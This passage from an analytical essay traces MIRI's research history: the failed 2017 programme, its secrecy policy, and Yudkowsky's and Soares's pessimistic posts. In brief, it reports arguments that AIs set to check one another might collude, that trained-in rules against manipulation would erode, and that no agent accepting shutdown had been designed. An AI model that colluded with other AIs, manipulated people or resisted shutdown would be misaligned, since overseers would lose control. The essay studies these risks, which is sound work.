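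He was disappointed, though, that this had taken so much time and that more exciting results had not come sooner. He still expected them "reasonably soon". MIRI pointed out that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research.

A year later, MIRI (2020) reported limited progress and said that its senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach. Soares was as well placed as anyone to judge the research, yet his forecasts of 2018 and 2019 had both been too optimistic. He may have been right that he was becoming less confused, but that feeling was the main sign of progress MIRI had offered, and it turned out to be a poor guide to whether concrete results were coming. This is a reason for caution about other research that MIRI judged mainly by how much clearer its researchers felt. Published theorems call for less caution, since other people can check the proofs.

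MIRI did not make the decision for lack of money. It had received about $6.4 million that year, most of it from Open Philanthropy, and chose not to hold a formal fundraiser until it had firmer plans. The pandemic may have hastened the decision. Many researchers had moved to quieter, more rural places, where they lived and worked together. MIRI found that they got feedback on their ideas faster and changed course more often, and it called the move away from the 2017 programme the biggest such change.

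Some of the programme's staff left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the research or turned to different experiments. MIRI did not name those who were leaving. Kmett also left later, going on to run software at Groq, which makes AI chips, and to found another hardware company, Positron AI. His departure is little evidence about the programme, because his work was mostly peripheral to MIRI's research. He described his role as looking for obstacles he could remove so that MIRI's work would go more smoothly.

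### What Soares meant by "largely failed"

Soares said that the project had failed "in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope in it" to keep devoting their main efforts to it. This describes two people's expectations and how they planned to spend their time. They might have lost hope in a sound idea that needed another twenty years. The project could also have failed in this sense and still taught them a good deal. MIRI let some of its staff continue the work.

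Soares was talking about the private research that had excited him most, the attempt to find practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent. He gave no separate verdict on transparent cognition or on the experiments with deeper alignment problems. He spoke only for himself and Yudkowsky, and did not report what Fallenstein thought. MIRI as a whole went further in a newsletter, saying that it had made less concrete progress than expected on the research it described in 2018 and was "scaling back" those directions.

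He was unsure why the project had failed and named three possible causes: mistakes in how MIRI carried it out, the inherent difficulty of the domain, and flaws in the underlying theory. Which of these was responsible matters a great deal to anyone considering similar research.

If MIRI carried out the project badly, a better team might succeed with the same ideas. MIRI's complaints about software development and Shlegeris's account of how hard it was to find suitable engineers are some evidence that it did. The people who stayed to rescue the research were also partly counting on poor execution being the problem, since MIRI hoped they might find and correct "failures in how we approached this research".

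If the domain is very hard, a better team would be slow too. Soares's 2019 report fits this explanation, because he and his colleagues had spent much of their time clarifying their own concepts before they could produce results. But a flawed theory could give researchers much the same experience, since those who start from the wrong concepts may also keep finding that they need to revise them, and may feel a little clearer each time.

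A flaw in the theory would be the most damaging explanation, because more time and better engineers would not fix it. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, which suggests that they did not think it was clearly wrong. But they had believed in it from the start, and they had not published it, so nobody else could look for a flaw. The evidence does not show which of the three causes was the most important, and more than one may have contributed.

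### The part played by the deadline

Soares said he lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard he believed alignment to be. He wrote that the field was "working under a deadline" and that if a project was going slowly enough, it was better to give it up and look for one with a real chance of influencing how people built the first AGI.

Someone who expected AGI much later could therefore accept everything Soares reported about the research and still reasonably continue it. The same applies to someone who thought alignment was easier and that a partial theory would be enough. Soares did not say whether his timelines had shortened since 2018 or the research had just been slower than he expected, so it is hard to tell how much of his verdict was about the research itself.

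The deadline would be an even better reason to stop if MIRI had found a more promising alternative, but it had not. It remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals it had seen from other groups, and expected its next work not to resemble the approaches popular elsewhere. MIRI might take on a more varied set of projects, commit to an entirely new approach or carry some of its old ideas forward in another form. Soares and Yudkowsky preferred this open-ended search to continuing the programme, which suggests they had lost much of their confidence in it, although a search can be worthwhile even when nobody knows what it will find.

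### Did the verdict cover agent foundations?

Some readers took the announcement to mean that MIRI was also giving up on agent foundations. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that it was scaling back the research directions it had begun in 2017, not the projects linked to agent foundations.

The institute's public work that year supports him. Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework in which the line between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration might be false. MIRI called these its most interesting public work of 2020.

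Citing "largely failed" as MIRI's judgment on agent foundations is therefore a mistake. That research continued until MIRI and the team parted ways in 2024. One reader replied to Bensinger that they had used "agent foundations" to mean any attempt at a foundational understanding of agency. The reader had a point in that broader sense, because MIRI was abandoning the approach its leaders had considered most promising.

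The two lines of research were also closely related. In a footnote to the 2018 announcement, Soares called the new work "quite contiguous with our Agent-Foundations-style research", unlike many of the alternatives he had been considering in 2015. He said it approached the same sort of problem from new angles, and that readers who were not excited about logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. He also welcomed his tiling result as a sign that different strands of MIRI's research were helping one another. By the same reasoning, the failure of the new work should be somewhat discouraging for agent foundations.

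How discouraging the failure should be for agent foundations depends on its cause. Bad software engineering would have almost no bearing on whether a theory of logical uncertainty or decision-making is correct or useful. If the domain was too difficult, the failure is more relevant, because agent foundations also requires people to understand reasoning and optimisation much better than they do now, and by the same deadline. A flaw in the theory would matter only if it lay in ideas that both lines of research shared, and MIRI has not said enough about the private work for outsiders to know whether it did.

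Agent foundations also had a more modest goal than the search for new foundations. It could succeed by giving AI developers clearer concepts, even if they kept using gradient descent, while the search had to produce a practical alternative. The search's failure is therefore stronger evidence against MIRI's hope of replacing gradient descent in time than against the value of agent foundations. But it left agent foundations without the most direct route MIRI had found from its theoretical ideas to the design of a working system.

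## Why did MIRI stop publishing most of its research, and what did that cost?

When MIRI described the 2017 programme in November 2018, it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI worried that its ideas might help people build more capable AI, and it expected its researchers to make faster progress in private. The policy cost MIRI less money than it had feared, but it cut researchers off from outside criticism and left the public unable to judge much of what MIRI's growing budget paid for.

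Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI was the first organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings, in a field where researchers routinely post their papers online. MIRI had already been cautious for years. In its announcement, Salamon recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although the result involved "no practical engineering at all".

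### Could a theory of alignment speed up AI?

MIRI explained its main worry with two examples from the history of computing, interval arithmetic and probability theory.

Computers store most numbers only approximately, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. For example, if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root must lie between 2 and 3. This method took careful thought about errors to work out, but it doesn't make computers any faster. Its only use is to guarantee that a result is no further off than the user assumed. If a theory of alignment were like this, MIRI should publish it as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt it.

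Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. This is true even though the theory can't pick out photographs of cats by itself, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. A good theory of how to direct a powerful optimiser might likewise show people new ways to build one, including people who did not care about safety.

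MIRI didn't know which example its own work would resemble. It thought nobody could reliably foresee what other ideas an insight might lead to five or ten years later, so it favoured caution and "potentially very long delays" before publishing.

This argument depends on how soon AGI arrives. If deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, MIRI's ideas would have had little time to influence how developers built it. Many of MIRI's staff thought it plausible that AGI was that close, but they disagreed with one another, and MIRI did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. This is in tension with MIRI's belief that it had to hurry, because haste matters most if AGI is near and publishing is most dangerous if AGI is far off. Someone unsure of the date can reasonably worry about both, but should not give both full weight.

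The two examples also show only that publication could do harm, not how likely this is. MIRI gave no probability in 2018, but a researcher on a small alignment team that later worked with Soares roughly estimated a similar risk. The team had worried that Soares's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up the company's work. The researcher guessed a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful at all. If it was, the chance of its spreading was perhaps 15% if the team was careful and 50% if the team talked to many people, which made the overall risk around 2.5% to 7.5%.

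The team had kept quiet because even a small risk like this could make a project harmful on balance if the project was unlikely to succeed. But the researcher had once thought the risk was up to three times as high, and concluded that the team had lacked the evidence for that estimate and should have shared more. Soares replied that he gave some probability to having ideas that could speed up AI if he tried, but that this was very different from being confident that any one of them worked.

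### Why MIRI expected to work better in private

According to MIRI, the fear of causing harm was already slowing its research. Staff knew that an idea about alignment might turn out to help capabilities, and checking took a lot of effort, so many of them, including Soares by his own account, shied away from having such ideas. MIRI thought these might include most of the important ideas. Under the new policy, researchers could have an idea and tell colleagues about it, and MIRI would consider the danger only if someone wanted to publish.

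MIRI had tried keeping research private on a small scale. It held retreats and set aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating approval process. Researchers reported thinking more freely there and having wider-ranging discussions. When Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *On MIRI's new research directions*, one reader recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defences in public because doing so might give attackers ideas.

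These reports are believable, but they are weak evidence that secrecy produces better research. They describe how the sessions felt, and MIRI did not compare their results with those of open sessions. A retreat also removes ordinary distractions, so it might have helped even if participants had been free to talk about it afterwards. MIRI did think that freedom from distraction was a benefit, and pointed to startup founders who found it useful to work in secret, but it did not regard this as a major reason for the policy.

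MIRI also wanted to spend less time writing. Soares said that people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why it was doing the research, so he doubted that his explanations were helping them much. He compared MIRI's work at the time to the journals of Michael Faraday, who discovered many facts about electricity and magnetism but could only express his intuitions in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later put them into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the journals and wait for the equations, and Soares thought most AI researchers could likewise wait until MIRI understood alignment better.

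The comparison also supports publishing unfinished work. As MIRI noted, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had kept his rough notes private until he could express his ideas properly, Maxwell could not have expressed them for him. Most readers would have gained nothing from MIRI's unfinished ideas, but MIRI could not know in advance which readers would.

There is also some tension between the claim that MIRI's ideas were too unfinished to help others and the fear that they would be used to build more capable AI. Both could be true, because an idea that is useless today may become important in ten years. But if outsiders could eventually develop MIRI's ideas for dangerous uses, they could presumably develop them for helpful ones too. To justify secrecy, MIRI needed a reason to think the harm would outweigh the help. One possible reason is that far more people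 work on capabilities than on alignment, although MIRI did not make this argument in the announcement.

### The costs MIRI predicted

MIRI expected secrecy to cause five problems. It would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and people elsewhere would miss insights that could have sped up their own work. MIRI would also get less feedback from visitors and other scientists, donors would struggle to tell whether its research was worth supporting, and keeping secrets would bring social and practical burdens. MIRI planned to work hard to limit the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. It thought it would probably face the other three problems in full.

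These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it no longer saw outreach as its particular strength, and it was less short of money.

*Recruitment.* Donald Hobson commented on Bensinger's post that the people who would make the breakthroughs might not be researchers yet. Someone who hoped to join MIRI in five years would be reading its work now, to see whether they were capable of it and to start thinking along the right lines. Hobson suggested putting even rough notes online once MIRI was confident they were safe. MIRI hired fewer engineers in the following year than Shlegeris had expected, but nobody has shown how much secrecy contributed.

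A doctoral student who posted as TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI agent does, and expected that duplicating what MIRI already knew would be frustrating. Ben Pace, another reader, thought the policy made sense for an institute that cared only about research progress, but called it "a very bad strategy" for building a field. If the 2017 programme produced little of value, outsiders missed few useful discoveries, but they also missed the chance to learn which approaches had failed. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that people hesitate to propose unusual ideas because they imagine MIRI has already tried something similar, failed, and never written it up. This is one writer's impression, but a published account of what MIRI had tried would remove that reason to hesitate.

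The best testimony on the feedback MIRI lost by not publishing comes from Demski, who worked on agent foundations there. In August 2024, after losing his job at MIRI, he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, and that he thought this slowed it down significantly. He acknowledged that some former colleagues disagreed. MIRI had predicted the loss of feedback but expected the policy to speed up its research overall, so Demski was disputing the policy's main practical justification. His opinion carries weight because he had seen the policy from inside for years, although he couldn't know how the same research would have gone in public.

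Demski also had trouble seeing how secret work would ever do any good. He wrote that there was always an idea at MIRI that if the researchers found something good enough, "something would happen", but it was unclear to him what. MIRI had said in 2018 that its findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI. It might publish them once they were clearer, or share them with a project that was committed to the common good, serious about security and interested in deconfusion. This was evidently not specific enough for Demski. He still thought that some work should be secret, but said his experience had left him somewhat burned out on it.

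*The burden of keeping secrets.* Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI became very secretive about research as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and others were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects.

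Taylor also says she was discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when people would develop AGI. She was told that a real conversation about the subject would make AGI come sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were.

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he recognised some of the conversations and felt misunderstood. His example concerned a plan for using advanced AI, and he did not address the secrecy rules. Taylor's account shows that secrecy was growing at MIRI at least a year before the 2018 announcement, but she left before that announcement, so it can't show how the later policy worked. The rules she describes also restricted conversation between colleagues, whereas MIRI justified the 2018 policy partly by saying it would let researchers share ideas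 more freely inside the institute.

### How donors decided without seeing the work

MIRI expected secrecy to put donors off, and it did put off at least one. An outside reviewer known as Larks compared the output of AI safety organisations with their budgets every year to advise donors. Larks had given money to MIRI for many years, but wrote in December 2018 that it was impossible to do so "in good faith" when MIRI disclosed so little. MIRI's large budget and reserves were another reason not to give.

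Larks accepted that some research might have to be secret, and that an organisation like MIRI might need to do it. If donors refused to fund secret work, researchers would be tempted to reveal dangerous ideas to get funding. But a charity might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, because its staff enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something wrong. If donors simply trusted such charities, they could expect some people to take advantage of them.

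One solution Larks considered was for major donors to read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else, but Larks had not heard of MIRI arranging this. In 2019, MIRI told donors that progress had been slower than it had hoped. Larks gave this little weight, reasoning that such reports mostly reflect how optimistic an organisation likes to sound.

A reader objected that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work even when it was public. Most academics had no interest in it, and sympathetic critics mainly said they did not see why it would help. Another reader pointed out that outside review had changed the mind of MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned reviews and later gave MIRI a large grant because of logical induction. The first reader agreed, and for that reason wanted MIRI to publish a few clear results.

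Kosoy, whose research MIRI funded and who continued to publish most of it, argued that people can judge an organisation by its public output even if some of its work is private. A donor who followed this sensible rule would credit MIRI for the agent foundations research it went on publishing, but not for the larger 2017 programme.

Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI. It had published its reasons for its 2016 and 2017 grants, but it did not publish a new assessment of the research for the next one. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), it set the amount by combining the judgments of committee members who decided on support for effective altruism organisations. It gave the same explanation in 2020, when it awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years, about three times the annual rate of the 2017 grant.

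The grant was MIRI's largest to date. Together with the rest of the 2019 money, it would cover about 60% of the budget that MIRI (2020) predicted for 2020 and 2021. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected, and MIRI did not explain the shortfall. Support in 2020 and 2021 was generous enough that MIRI held no fundraiser for the next several years.

MIRI had therefore overestimated how much the policy would hurt its funding. But the grants are poor evidence that the secret research was going well. Members of the committee may have known more about that research than the public did, but Open Philanthropy did not say so. It made the largest grant only eight months before MIRI announced that the 2017 programme had largely failed.

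Donors were still asking about the missing information in December 2025, when MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. In an online discussion, one person asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs and their costs. For projects too dangerous to describe, this person suggested that MIRI could at least report the hours spent, the kind of project and whether it was still running.

A MIRI employee replied that MIRI had closed its research for fear of speeding up AI, but that this was not why it published no such lists. MIRI wanted to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. The employee said that donors who wanted to pay for a specific product should give MIRI less money. Some donors will accept this frank answer, but it means that MIRI left out some information for reasons unrelated to safety. It could have published hours and costs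 without giving up its policy, because they would reveal very little about how to build an AI.

### A failed theory or a failed project?

MIRI does not seem to have released the theory or software of the 2017 programme, or a detailed account of what went wrong. When the potential donor asked about failed projects, the employee said a "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI was already moving away from the 2017 programme by the end of 2020, so outsiders can't tell whether the employee meant its final stage or something that came after it.

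Publication would have helped show which of Soares's three possible causes made the programme fail. Other researchers could have tried to build on the theory, and engineers could have judged from the software whether the work was competent and where it got stuck. Because MIRI published neither, outsiders can't tell whether the idea was bad or good but badly carried out, and they can't learn much from the failure about whether to try something similar.

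Agent foundations is easier to assess, because anyone can read the work on logical induction, Cartesian frames or infra-Bayesianism and check the proofs. But the policy covered most of MIRI's research, and the published results may not be typical of the rest. Researchers may have kept some good work private because it seemed dangerous, and left some failed attempts unpublished because they saw no reason to write them up. Readers therefore can't tell from the public results how often researchers tried something and got nowhere.

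The case for keeping the 2017 programme secret after it failed depends on why it failed. If the theory was wrong, publishing it would probably do little to speed up AI, and would save other people from repeating the mistake. If the theory was sound but MIRI carried it out badly, a better-funded company might succeed with it, and MIRI's original worry would still apply. Readers can't tell from MIRI's silence which explanation it believes, because the researchers may have had no time to write up abandoned work, and some of those who knew it best had left.

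## What did the pessimistic posts of 2021 and 2022 say about progress in theory?

Between November 2021 and July 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares told the public that humanity would probably not survive the arrival of AGI. They wrote mostly about how hard alignment is and how weak the whole field was, and much less about MIRI's own theory. Yudkowsky admitted that MIRI had failed to design an AI that accepts being shut down, and praised a few ideas by its researchers. Soares thought that research like MIRI's would need about a century at its recent pace. Neither called for an end to this research, and Soares wanted far more people to attempt work of this kind.

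### Yudkowsky's verdict on the field in 2021

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests, most of them anonymous, in an online chat. MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. When a guest asked what he would have the field's researchers work on if he could dictate it, he said that he didn't know, that the situation looked "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

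His reasons were mainly technical. He expected that whoever built AGI first would have between a few months and two years before someone else did the same. In that time they would have to align a system powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one, and he thought this was too hard. He imagined training an AI at an early stage to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts. If its developers then made it far more capable without retraining it, its general grasp of arithmetic would probably override the exception. He thought a trained-in rule against manipulating people would fail in the same way, because manipulation helps with almost any goal. A guest objected that an AI would need deeper corrections than this to be useful at all, and that its designers would probably notice such faults while it was still weak.

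That argument concerns how trained systems behave and doesn't depend on the quality of MIRI's theorems. Yudkowsky came closer to discussing progress in theory when someone asked about the growth of the safety community. He thought almost everyone in it avoided the central problems and chose projects that were sure to end in a publishable paper. One exception was Christiano, who was at least trying to have foundational ideas. Yudkowsky considered those ideas all wrong, but said that "if we had another 10 of him, something might go right". He also made an exception for Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, though he expected him to get "far too little done far too late". He credited Stuart Armstrong with good work on formalising the shutdown problem.

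Only one of Yudkowsky's remarks was about MIRI's results in general. He said that current and former staff had come up with "some actually-useful notions here and there", such as Taylor's quantilisation. An ordinary optimiser takes whichever action it rates highest, which may be something extreme that its makers never foresaw. A quantiliser starts from a range of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from, say, the best-rated tenth. Yudkowsky did not mention logical induction or embedded agency. An omission in a chat is weak evidence, but this was still a modest assessment from MIRI's founder of eight years' work.

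According to MIRI's later summary, he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment, and he had no promising ideas for research that would change this. His lack of promising ideas is unsurprising, since he had lost hope in the 2017 programme only nine months before the chat.

In a discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed that nobody should deploy an AI system without first proving limits on its behaviour. For example, one might use formal descriptions of a robot butler, its software and the building to prove that it will never leave the house. Yudkowsky asked what a theorem that guaranteed safety would look like. One can prove bounds on the rounding errors in a neural network's arithmetic, but these have nothing to do with whether the network is trying to harm anyone. Even if AI became much easier to interpret, someone would still have to show that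 the goal written into the theorem matched what people meant by it.

This was consistent with MIRI's emphasis on deconfusion. Researchers can't prove that an AI is safe until they can state what they want to prove, and Yudkowsky did not think anybody could.

He suggested preparing for a "miracle" rather than concluding that research was pointless, meaning any development that showed the situation to be more hopeful than he believed. MIRI's summary lists preparations that would help in many such cases, including the capacity to run large, secret machine learning experiments and a search for exceptional researchers with new ideas. The existing theoretical agenda is not on that list. One guest thought he underrated small results, since people solve big problems by solving many small ones. He replied that the guest probably expected AGI to take longer and alignment to be easier. His judgment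 of the research, like the 2020 verdict on the 2017 programme, depended on how much time he thought was left.

### What MIRI tried in the meantime

Yudkowsky told his guests that he had a few "stupid ideas" to investigate in machine learning, but no trusted team to work on them in private. In late November 2021, MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project, an experiment it could run in public. MIRI wanted to know whether language models would become easier to understand if developers trained them to write down their thoughts.

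Hardly any suitable training text existed, so MIRI offered to pay people to write some. It wanted long text adventures, in which a player types an action and a game master describes what happens next, with a record of what the game master was thinking at each step. MIRI offered $200,000 in total for the first ten adventures and a further $1 million for a set of a hundred.

Like the 2017 programme, the project aimed to make an AI's thinking visible. But it no longer tried to replace gradient descent, because a language model would learn from these examples in the usual way. MIRI was therefore willing to experiment with the kind of system it had once hoped to avoid. Yudkowsky doubted that this approach could go very far. In June 2022 he wrote that words "only trace our real thoughts", and that the deeper layers of human thinking never appear in any dataset.

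### What was serious in "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", and readers disagreed about whether he meant it. Bensinger replied in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. He said the post was an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views except for two jokes. One was the title, because a belief that the odds are terrible is not a strategy. The other was the answer to the post's sixth question, where Yudkowsky half pretended that everything before it had been an April Fool's joke.

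Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), summarised Yudkowsky's views: alignment was extremely hard, nobody had a plan that could plausibly work, and people should try to maximise the log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds the same amount to their logarithm. Raising the chance from 0.01% to 0.02% therefore counts for about as much as raising it from one in three to one in two. Yudkowsky called such gains "dignity". He wanted to give people an achievable goal without pretending that success was likely. Ladish agreed with the strategy but found the name depressing. He preferred to think like a card player who is losing badly and plays for the few draws that could still win the game.

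Some readers took the post to mean that MIRI had given up, which Bensinger denied. He confirmed that the people with the most influence over MIRI's research decisions mostly thought humanity's chances were very low. But MIRI's researchers did not have to agree, or get Yudkowsky's or Soares's approval to choose a direction, so those working on agent foundations could continue whatever their leaders believed. Bensinger still recommended trying to solve alignment, especially by new approaches. He thought that finding techniques that produce more understandable AI was among the most useful things anyone could do.

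He also pointed out that the pessimism was old. In 2014, according to the *Financial Times*, Soares gave only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative spirit impressed him. It fell again when the politics of AI got worse and he decided that some of the important people at the conference understood the problem less well than he had thought.

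None of these changes was related to results in logic or decision theory. Soares's odds were already about as low when MIRI's agenda was new, so his low odds in 2022 are poor evidence that the agenda had since failed. But Bensinger said that both men had become gloomier over the years and less sure which actions would help. The end of the 2017 programme may well have contributed to that.

### What five MIRI researchers thought of the odds

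Bensinger rejected the interpretation that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5%. He cited a survey he had run about a year earlier among people working on AI risk. The relevant question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do or optimise what the people deploying them intended.

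Five MIRI researchers replied, putting the chance of this kind of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Bensinger warned that the five might be more or less pessimistic than their colleagues. MIRI had expected to have 20 research staff in early 2020, though some had since left.

The replies show that MIRI's researchers did not all share Yudkowsky's outlook, but not what any of them thought about agent foundations, because the question was about the outcome, not its causes. A researcher who was very pleased with MIRI's theorems could still have answered 98% if they expected AGI to arrive soon or developers to ignore the theory.

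### Yudkowsky's list of 2022

In June 2022, Yudkowsky set out his case in 43 numbered points in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He began by saying that he would accept any method of building a sufficiently powerful AGI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not require a proof of safety or an AI that shared human values exactly, so he was not faulting alignment research for falling short of mathematical certainty.

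Yudkowsky also did not think the problem was impossible. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work. He compared the situation to the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is complicated and works badly in networks with many layers. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, works far better. Yudkowsky expected the first dangerous AI to arrive while people still had only the "sigmoids" of alignment. He thought they would have to succeed on the first attempt, because failure would kill everyone.

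He also wrote that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why training can produce general ability, but that alignment has no such core. This is compatible with his previous point, despite the apparent contradiction, if it is mainly about what training finds by itself. A developer who rewards good performance may get general intelligence without understanding it, but can't expect to get alignment the same way. People might still discover simple methods of alignment by thinking, so his claim makes theoretical understanding more important.

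He was harsher than in 2021 about what researchers had achieved. He wrote that the field was "not making real progress" and would be unable to recognise such progress if it happened, and that a billion dollars would mostly buy noise. His one explicit admission about MIRI's research was that it had "tried and failed" to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets itself be shut down, one of the problems in the 2014 agenda. He did not assess the work on logical uncertainty or tiling.

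The list touches on the subject of MIRI's work on programs that play against copies of themselves, but as a source of danger. Yudkowsky argued that superintelligent AIs able to reason about one another's code could make reliable agreements, and that people, who can't do this, would be left out. If developers set one AI to check another, the two might join forces. If he was right, the theory had already helped someone see why a safety plan would fail, though this was a much smaller use than MIRI had hoped for.

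He also thought that a world that survived would have started earlier, and that half the people who went into string theory would have gone into alignment instead and "made real progress there". He evidently believed that theoretical talent could make headway, given enough people and time, but he did not think he could hire such people at short notice. He doubted that famous researchers from other fields would know where the real difficulties were, and he thought only he could tell good work from bad for the funders. He had tried "really really hard" to replace himself before his health got worse, but had not succeeded.

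### Soares's estimate of a century

Soares gave the most direct judgment of agent foundations in July 2022, when he reviewed the field's main research proposals. He asked whether each proposal, if it succeeded, would help with a problem he called the "sharp left turn". He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would suddenly start to work in many new domains, and that whatever had kept it aligned until then would not carry over.

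Soares thought at least nine of the approaches either assumed the problem away or were attempts to get around it. In his view, about three were aimed at part of the problem itself. MIRI supported all three, and he named Kosoy and Garrabrant among the researchers. He rated one or two others similarly, including John Wentworth's attempt to show that very different minds will form many of the same concepts. Soares admitted that his high opinion of the MIRI-supported work was no coincidence, because MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, almost everyone whose research he saw this way.

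He believed that these researchers had identified aspects of thinking that people do find confusing, and that becoming less confused about them might help. But he thought they were working on parts of the problem that were too small, and making progress too slowly. He expected that, at the pace of the past decade, such research would take "a century" to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them. In a footnote he added that he had worked on the problem himself for a few years, failed, and found that he "wasn't all that good at it."

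Soares still wanted more of this research. He wrote that early breakthroughs might lead to others and bring the time needed below a century, or that one of fifty people might find the crucial thread where the existing three to six had not. Three to six people working for a century is 300 to 600 person-years, which fifty people could complete in 6 to 12 years. Research doesn't divide up so neatly, and Soares did not claim that it would, but the arithmetic shows that his estimate was as much a complaint about the number of researchers as about the theory.

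He also did not derive his figure of a century from anything, and MIRI's yearly grades had never measured how much of the subject was left. Soares's predictions for the 2017 programme had been too optimistic, so a century might be too short. It could also be much too long if one good idea would make the rest easy, as he hoped.

He illustrated the central difficulty by returning to his diamond example of 2015, this time with an AI that developers train instead of a computer with almost unlimited power. He wrote that researchers still had "basically no idea" how to make an AGI reliably pursue even this goal.

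Soares thought this was because very few people were working on the problem, not because it was unusually difficult. He called it "normally hard" and predicted "death by problem not assailed".

Two replies to Soares's post address whether theory was the right response. One commenter, who had co-written one of the proposals he criticised, a method for training AI to be truthful, agreed that it did not address the hard part and said it was never meant to. This commenter could not yet see the hard part clearly, feared that attacking it too early would produce work that missed the point, and thought it might be better to study related questions and return to it later. The other commenter had designed an idealised agent and proved that, with one parameter set high enough, it would not try to kill everyone but would eventually match human intelligence. The design is too slow to run and assumes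 that the true description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses. The commenter considered both limitations ordinary computer science problems and could not understand why almost nobody discussed the result. The first reply is a reason to be patient with indirect work. The second suggests that Soares's list may have left out some theory, although a proof with such strong assumptions is open to the same doubts about relevance as MIRI's own work.

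### Does one group's failure show that a problem is hard?

Christiano had been the Open Philanthropy adviser most sympathetic to MIRI's agenda in 2016. In June 2022 he answered Yudkowsky's list with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, in which he accepted much of the diagnosis. He agreed that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties, that relatively few researchers worked on the problems that mattered most, and that no existing plan was very likely to work without a lot of revision. He also agreed that researchers in other fields choose problems just within their reach, and that nobody had chosen alignment for that reason.

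Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about what this implied. He thought Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment was hard came largely from his own experience of working on it. But society had put very little effort into the problem, and Christiano thought MIRI would probably be unable to make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. He therefore considered MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility "not much evidence" that corrigibility was unworkable. He thought people mostly did not know how hard alignment was, and that it might well be very hard.

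A group's failure to solve a problem is stronger evidence that the problem is very hard if the group is good at solving ordinary research problems, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how good MIRI was. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a group fails at very hard problems 99% of the time and at ordinary ones 90% of the time. Someone who at first thought the two kinds were equally likely would, after seeing the group fail, put the chance that the problem was very hard at about 52%. If the group failed at only half of the ordinary problems it tried, that chance would be about 66%.

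Christiano's argument defends the theory by faulting MIRI. If MIRI was too weak or too small to solve ordinary problems, its slow progress is no reason for a stronger group to avoid agent foundations. But anyone who rates MIRI's researchers highly, as many of its supporters did, should take the slow progress as a worse sign for the subject, because it suggests that the problems themselves are hard.

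He had a related objection to how Yudkowsky dismissed other people's research. Yudkowsky would find a flaw in one version of an idea and become pessimistic about the whole direction, even though later researchers could choose a better version. To show that a line of research is hopeless, one has to argue that no version researchers might try will work. The same objection applies equally to critics of agent foundations who point to a slow algorithm or an unrealistic assumption.

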